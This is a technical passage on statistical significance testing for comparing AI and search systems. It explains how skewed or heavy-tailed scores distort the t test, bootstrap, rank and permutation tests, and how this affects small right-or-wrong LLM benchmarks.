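The t test doesn't require normal scores, because its p-value depends on how $t$ varies from one sample to the next, which depends mostly on the mean of the $n$ differences. If the differences have skewness $\gamma$, their mean has skewness $\gamma/\sqrt n$, so a skewness of 2 falls to 0.4 with 25 items.

But $t$ is more sensitive to skew than the mean is, because its standard error comes from the same items. Suppose the differences have a long right tail. A sample that misses the tail has too low a mean and too small a standard deviation, and both push $t$ far below zero. A sample that includes a tail value has a high mean but also a large standard deviation, so $t$ is only moderately positive. When the true mean difference is zero, the first-order approximation is

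$$P(t\le -x)\approx \Phi(-x)+\frac{\gamma\,(2x^2+1)\,\varphi(x)}{6\sqrt n}$$

where $\Phi(-x)$ is the probability under the normal distribution and $\varphi$ is the normal density. For $P(t\ge x)$, the correction has a minus sign. With a skewness of 2, a one-sided test at the 5% level ($x$ = 1.645) has these false positive rates:

| Items | Wrongly finds a negative difference | Wrongly finds a positive difference |
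|---|---|---|
| 25 | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| 100 | 7.2% | 2.8% |
| 400 | 6.1% | 3.9% |
| 2,500 | 5.4% | 4.6% |

In a two-sided test the errors on the two sides largely cancel, but not completely in small samples. With 25 items and $x$ = 1.96, the formula gives 5.9% on one side and −0.9% on the other. A probability can't be negative, so the true total is above 5%.

The one-sided error favours the system that occasionally does very badly, because some samples happen to miss its rare bad results, as in Patterson and colleagues' PuddleWorld runs. If A occasionally costs far more than usual, A's cost minus B's has a long right tail, and the test too often finds A cheaper. If A occasionally gets a very low quality score, the difference has a long left tail, and the test too often finds A better.

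Owen (2025), in *Better bootstrap t confidence intervals for the mean*, collects several rules for how many items are enough, including the familiar figure of 30. A much stricter rule requires each one-sided error rate to be within 10% of its intended 2.5%. To meet it with exponential data (skewness 2), the t test needs 4,815 values, close to the 4,600 or so from the formula above. A rule by Boos and Hughes-Oliver requires only that a 95% interval cover the true mean at least 94% of the time, which takes about $(5.66\,\gamma)^2$ values, or 128 for a skewness of 2. By the same rule, some highly skewed online shopping data needed at least 114,000.

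AI costs can be just as demanding. In the earlier lognormal example, if the two systems' costs vary independently, their differences have a skewness of about 33, and the rule requires roughly 35,000 tasks. By the usual approximation, about 330 tasks are enough to detect the gap 80% of the time, so a study can find a significant difference with far fewer tasks than it needs for a reliable error rate.

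Heavy tails without skew do less harm to the t test. Suppose one difference has a very large value $M$ and all the others are close to zero. The mean and the standard error are then both about $M/n$, so $t$ is close to 1 however large $M$ is. A symmetric heavy tail therefore tends to make the t test too cautious, which lowers its power but does not add false positives. *Robustness and accuracy of methods for high dimensional data analysis* (2010) compares $t$ with a version that uses the true standard deviation, and finds that $t$ is more robust to heavy tails but somewhat more affected by skewness.

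### Bootstrapping the mean

The bootstrap shift method from the opening section gives too many false positives even on normal data. The standard deviation of its redrawn means is slightly too small, by a factor of $\sqrt{(n-1)/n}$, and unlike the t distribution, the method does not allow for error in the estimated standard deviation. At the 5% level, its false positive rate on normal data is about 9% with 11 items, 6.7% with 25, 5.8% with 50 and 5.4% with 100.

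Skew adds to this because the shift test slides the bootstrap distribution to zero without reversing it, which leaves the long tail on the wrong side. In a one-sided test, this replaces the factor $2x^2+1$ in the formula above with $3x^2$, which is about a third larger at $x$ = 1.96.

The *bootstrap t*, or studentised bootstrap, corrects for skew by bootstrapping $t$ instead of the mean:

1. Compute the mean difference $\bar d$ and its standard error $SE$.
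2. Redraw $n$ items with replacement, and compute their mean $\bar d^*$ and standard error $SE^*$.
3. Store $t^* = (\bar d^*-\bar d)/SE^*$, and repeat about 2,000 times.
4. Find the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the stored values, $q_{low}$ and $q_{high}$.
5. Report the interval from $\bar d - q_{high}\,SE$ to $\bar d - q_{low}\,SE$.

The bootstrap t test replaces the percentiles of Student's t distribution with percentiles that reflect the skew of the data. According to *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (2014), it needs 101 values from an exponential distribution to meet a strict standard for accuracy, while a t test adjusted for skewness needs 220 and the ordinary t test needs thousands.

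The *BCa bootstrap* (bias-corrected and accelerated) keeps the redrawn means but changes which of their percentiles mark the ends of the interval. For a mean, one of its two adjustments, the acceleration, is $g_1/(6\sqrt n)$, which also appears in the skew formula. In the eleven-item example the acceleration is about −0.09, and BCa uses roughly the 0.5th and 93rd percentiles instead of the 2.5th and 97.5th. The interval therefore extends further towards A's two large losses.

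BCa and the bootstrap t both lose their first-order skew error as samples grow, but they behave differently in small samples. Owen compared them on samples of 2 to 20 values. The BCa intervals were short and often missed the true mean far more than 5% of the time. The bootstrap t came much closer to 95% coverage, but its intervals were long and sometimes infinite. If a redrawn sample contains only copies of one value, its standard error is zero and $t^*$ is infinite. Such samples are very rare for continuous data but common for counts, and Owen found infinite intervals with as many as 19 values. The proposed fix gives every item a random positive weight instead of redrawing some items and leaving others out. This produced shorter intervals than the ordinary bootstrap t and better coverage than BCa.

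No correction of this kind helps if the variance is infinite. The largest value in the sample is missing from about 37% of redrawn samples, appears once in another 37%, and appears two or more times in the rest. This hardly matters when the variance is finite and the sample is large. In the Pareto example with index 1.5, however, that value's contribution to the sample mean is about as large as the mean's error, so the spread of the redrawn means depends on how large the value happened to be. A larger sample does not help, because its largest value has just as much influence. K. B. Athreya proved in 1987 that the ordinary bootstrap of the mean fails in this setting.

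### Two simulations of search engines with opposite results

The formulas describe one cause of error at a time. To learn how tests behave on realistic scores, researchers simulate systems known to be equal and count how often each test gives a false positive. The most detailed simulations are in information retrieval, where two research groups have reached opposite conclusions.

Urbano, Lima and Hanjalic (2019), in *Statistical Significance Testing in Information Retrieval*, fitted statistical models to pairs of search engines from TREC. The models describe how each engine's scores vary over topics (search requests) and how strongly the two engines' scores on the same topic are related. They then gave both engines the same score distribution, so that their true means were equal, and generated scores on new topics. With 50 topics and a 5% threshold, the t test and the permutation test (which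 randomly swaps the two systems' scores on each topic) had false positive rates of 5%. The bootstrap shift test had a rate of 5.9%, almost exactly what its flaw would produce on normal data. The Wilcoxon and sign tests had too many false positives on most metrics, and the excess grew with larger samples.

They also simulated engines that truly differed and counted how often a test found the worse engine significantly better, which is known as a *Type III error*. With 50 topics and a true gap of 0.01 in average precision (a measure of how highly an engine ranks relevant documents), the t test found a significant difference in 9.5% of simulations. The worse engine was ahead in about one in 14 of those.

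Urbano, Corsi and Hanjalic (2021), in *How do Metric Score Distributions affect the Type I Error Rate*, looked for the cause in the same data, over 50,000 fitted models and 25 million simulations with 25, 50 or 100 topics. The t test's error rate stayed close to 5% almost everywhere, and the bootstrap test's was too high but got closer to 5% with more topics. The Wilcoxon test's error rate depended on the *copula*, the part of the model that links the two engines' scores. Of the eleven copula families, only the Tawn can produce skewed differences between those scores, and with it the Wilcoxon test's false positive rate on average precision was 15%, after adjustment for the other factors. That rate rose steadily with the skewness of the differences, while the t test's barely changed on that metric.

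Parapar, Losada and colleagues (2019), in *Using Score Distributions to Compare Statistical Significance Tests for Information Retrieval Evaluation*, found the reverse. For each engine and query, they fitted a model of the engine's relevance scores for documents. They then drew two result lists from the same model, computed the average precision of each, and tested the differences over up to 50 queries. The Wilcoxon and permutation tests had false positive rates near 5%, while the t test, the sign test and the bootstrap had rates below 5%. When one engine was better and there were more than 30 queries, the Wilcoxon and sign tests detected the difference most often.

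The designs explain most of the disagreement. In Parapar and colleagues' simulation, both lists for a query come from the same model, so a difference of +0.1 is exactly as likely as one of −0.1. The Wilcoxon test requires this symmetry. Results also vary much more on some queries than on others, so the pooled differences are symmetric but heavy-tailed. That would explain why the t test is cautious and the rank tests have more power. The sign test is cautious for a simpler reason: with 50 untied queries, its exact false positive rate can be 3.3% or 6.5% but nothing in between.

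Urbano and colleagues' engines had equal score distributions but were not always interchangeable. The two systems in the earlier example have the same five scores in a different order, so B is 1 point ahead on four items and 4 points behind on the fifth. If these five pairs of scores are equally common in a large population, the t test is significant in 5.8% of samples of 100 items. The Wilcoxon test is significant in 74%, always in B's favour.

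Urbano and colleagues count all of those Wilcoxon results as false positives, which is correct for someone who wants to know which system has the higher mean. But the median difference is +1, so some of the Wilcoxon test's "errors" in the simulation are correct answers to a different question. The 15% rate measures how often an analyst would be misled by reporting them as differences in means. Urbano and colleagues acknowledge that the test concerns medians, but reply that people commonly use it for means by assuming symmetry. Their simulations show how the test behaves when that assumption fails.

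In *Testing the Tests*, a 2021 follow-up, Parapar and two colleagues objected that fitting scores with preselected families of distributions favours tests like the t test. Urbano and colleagues found that the t test did equally well with flexible, non-parametric fits. They added that most of their fitted copulas were symmetric, so if their design favoured any test, it was the Wilcoxon test.

Which simulation is more relevant depends on the comparison. Parapar and colleagues' version resembles testing a model against a rerun of itself, where chance affects only the answers. Urbano and colleagues' version better fits a comparison of two different language models, because models with the same average can have different strengths, which makes skewed differences possible.

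The dispute extends to comparisons of many systems. *Towards Reliable Testing for Multiple Information Retrieval System Comparisons* (Otero, Parapar and Barreiro, 2025) compares 3, 5 or 10 simulated engines at once. Ten engines make 45 pairs, and testing each at the 5% level would often produce false positives. The *Benjamini-Hochberg procedure* limits their expected share among the reported differences. It sorts the $k$ p-values, finds the largest $j$ for which the $j$-th smallest is at most $0.05\,j/k$, and reports the $j$ smallest as significant. With this correction and 50 topics, the Wilcoxon test produced at least one false positive in about 5% of simulations in which all engines were equal, and had more power than the corrected t test. Otero and colleagues recommend the Wilcoxon test with this correction.

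Their simulation draws equal engines from the same model for each topic, so the differences are again symmetric. They also sampled topics from real results for 35 engines on 687 topics, and the Wilcoxon test again had the most power. But they counted 590 of the 595 pairs as truly different and analysed only those, so a test that reports differences too readily could look good in this experiment.

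The choice matters in practice because some evaluation software makes it automatically. *Spark-LLM-Eval* (Mitra, 2026) presents a tool for test sets of up to millions of examples. The tool recommends the Wilcoxon test for continuous scores that are not normal, whatever the sample size, and uses the Shapiro-Wilk test as one of its normality checks. Large samples usually fail that check, as Frumento found, and the Wilcoxon test is also most likely to detect skew in large samples. With 10,000 items from the five-item population, the Wilcoxon test would almost certainly favor B, although the means are equal.

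### Separate runs with differently shaped scores

Repeated training runs of two algorithms are not paired, so the analyst compares two separate groups. The usual choice for means is *Welch's t test*, which allows the two groups to have different variances:

$$t=\frac{\bar A-\bar B}{\sqrt{s_A^2/n_A+s_B^2/n_B}}$$

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2019), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, tested six methods on simulated scores with normal, lognormal and bimodal (two-peaked) distributions. They gave both algorithms the same mean for tests of means and the same median for rank tests, then counted false positives at the 5% level.

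When both algorithms had the same distribution, most tests kept their false positive rates close to 5% with enough runs. Skew does little harm in this case because subtracting one mean from the other cancels it, which is also why the t test did well on Rochon and colleagues' exponential groups. But the bootstrap gave far too many false positives in small samples, and Colas and colleagues advise against using it with fewer than 50 runs.

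Score distributions with different shapes caused more trouble. When one algorithm's scores were normal and the other's were lognormal with twice the standard deviation, Welch's test had a false positive rate of about 10%. Colas and colleagues report that more runs did not help, but this can hold only for the range they tested, since the error from skew shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$. They still recommend Welch's test, with a significance threshold of 0.01 instead of 0.05 when in doubt.

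The rank tests did much worse on these pairs, and extra runs made them worse still. Colas and colleagues describe the Mann-Whitney test as a comparison of medians, which is true only if the two distributions have the same shape and differ by a shift. The test takes all pairs of one A run and one B run and compares the share in which A scores higher with one half. That share can differ from one half even when the medians are equal.

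Suppose A's scores are exponential and B's are normal, both with a standard deviation of 1 and a median of 0. A random run of A scores higher than a random run of B 55.7% of the time. With 200 runs of each, the Mann-Whitney test gives a significant result about half the time. A does tend to score higher, but an analyst who concludes from the test that A has the higher median is wrong.

The test can also fail when the share is exactly one half, because its p-value uses a variance calculated for identical distributions. Suppose half of B's runs score above all of A's and the other half score below all of them. Neither algorithm is favoured, but the test statistic depends only on how many of B's runs land in the upper group, and its variance is 1.5 times what the test assumes. With many runs, the false positive rate is about 11%, and adding more runs does not lower it. Colas and colleagues found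 a rate above 10% at every sample size when they compared two bimodal distributions, one twice as spread out as the other.

Despite these risks, rank tests can have more power than t tests. With two lognormal distributions of the same shape, a gap of half a standard deviation and 30 runs each, the Mann-Whitney test detected the gap 80% of the time and Welch's test 54%. With 50 runs the figures were 96% and 72%. Because one distribution is a shifted copy of the other, the gap between the means equals the gap between the medians, so both tests were testing for the same difference. Rank tests are a good choice when a change shifts all scores by about the same amount. On the two bimodal distributions with unequal spreads, Welch's test had more power, with 69% against 33% for the Mann-Whitney test at 50 runs.

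### Permutation tests of medians

Smucker and colleagues recommend the permutation test partly because it can use any statistic. For two separate groups, the analyst repeatedly shuffles the labels "A" and "B" among all the runs and counts how often the shuffled groups differ by at least as much as the real ones. The false positive rate is exactly the chosen significance level if the two systems have identical score distributions. Chung and Romano (2013), in *Exact and asymptotically robust permutation tests*, examined the case where the distributions share only a mean or a median.

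Shuffling mixes the two groups, so the test learns how much the statistic would vary if every run came from the mixture. For means, this gives the right variance in large samples if the groups are equally large or have equal variances. For medians, equal group sizes are not enough. The variance of a sample median depends on the density of scores at the median, so the test is generally valid only if both systems have the same density there. With $f_A$ and $f_B$ as the two densities and equal groups, the permutation variance and the true variance are proportional to

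$$\frac{4}{(f_A+f_B)^2}\quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1}{2f_A^2}+\frac{1}{2f_B^2}$$

Suppose two systems have the same median but B's scores are spread twice as widely, so $f_B$ is half of $f_A$. The true variance is then 1.4 times the permutation variance, and a permutation test at the 5% level has a false positive rate of about 10%, regardless of the number of runs. Analysts who switch to the median because two systems behave differently are likely to face this problem.

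Chung and Romano's remedy is to studentise the difference in medians, as in the bootstrap t. The analyst divides the difference by an estimate of its standard error, which a bootstrap can supply, and recomputes both after every shuffle. The test is still exact when the distributions are identical, and its false positive rate approaches 5% in large samples when only the medians are equal. *Permutation Tests at Nonparametric Rates* (2021) extends the remedy to a wider range of comparisons.

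### Small tests with right-or-wrong answers

Language-model benchmarks can be small because expert-written questions are expensive. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated right-or-wrong scores for models with accuracies spread evenly between 0 and 1. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval (the accuracy plus or minus 1.96 standard errors) contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals also contained it less than 95% of the time.

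This happens partly because scores are skewed near the ends of the scale, and partly because the standard error shrinks to zero when every answer is right. A model that answers all 20 questions correctly gets an interval from 100% to 100%. The bootstrap gives the same interval, because every redrawn sample also contains only correct answers.

The *Wilson interval* solves this by asking which true accuracies are compatible with the result, using the standard error that each candidate accuracy would imply. With $\hat p$ as the observed accuracy and $z$ = 1.96, it is

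$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

For 20 right answers out of 20, this gives 84% to 100%. A Bayesian interval that assumes beforehand that all accuracies are equally likely gives almost the same range. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations, the coverage of both methods stayed close to 95% even with few questions.

They also simulated pairs of models answering the same questions, and the normal approximation and the bootstrap again did badly in small samples. They recommend a Bayesian method that models the correlation between the two sets of answers. For a yes-or-no verdict, McNemar's exact test is also safe, because its false positive rate cannot exceed 5% at any sample size.

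For right-or-wrong scores, the mean difference is the share of questions that only A gets right minus the share that only B gets right, so it is zero exactly when wins and losses are equally likely. All untied differences have the same size, so the Wilcoxon test ranks them equally and reduces to counting wins. The choice between t tests and rank tests therefore matters only for the accuracy of their p-values in small samples.

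### Why no test of the mean is safe for every distribution

The t test, the bootstrap t and Welch's test all need a sample that is large enough given how heavy the distribution's tail is. Bahadur and Savage proved in 1956 that no test can avoid this requirement entirely. Their theorem, as Owen states it, applies to any set of distributions that contains only distributions with a finite mean, includes one for every possible mean, and includes every mixture of its members. Any test that keeps its false positive rate for every distribution in such a set is useless.

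Suppose a test has a false positive rate of at most 5% for every distribution. A leads B by 2 points on average, and the test detects this lead on 1,000 items with probability $\beta$. Now change the population so that one item in 100,000 is a loss of about 200,000 points for A, which brings the mean difference to zero. About 99% of samples of 1,000 items contain no such loss and look just like samples from the original population, so the test still detects a lead with probability at least $\beta$ minus 1%. Since this is now a false positive, $\beta$ can be at most 6%. Making the loss rarer and larger lowers this limit to 5%, so the test would detect a real lead no more often than its allowed false positive rate.

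Scores with known limits escape the theorem, because a loss of 200,000 points is impossible on a scale from 0 to 1. *Hoeffding's inequality* then gives an interval that is valid for every distribution within the limits. For the mean paired difference on $n$ items with scores between 0 and 1, its half-width at 95% confidence is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln 40}{n}}$$

On 500 tasks, Hoeffding's interval has a half-width of 12 percentage points. The normal approximation gives 2.6 points if the two systems are nearly equal and disagree on 9% of the tasks. Newer methods that also use the observed variance give narrower intervals than Hoeffding's, but Owen notes that these are still much wider than the normal approximation's.

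Limits on the scores are little use when they are far from the usual values. With a spending cap of $100 per task, Hoeffding's interval for the difference in mean cost on 500 tasks has a half-width of $12, while the two systems in the lognormal example cost $3.08 and $1.70 on average. For costs, an analyst has to assume something about the shape of the tail instead. *A More Robust t-Test* (2020) assumes the tails are approximately Pareto, which makes its test more reliable than the ordinary t test when tails are moderately heavy.
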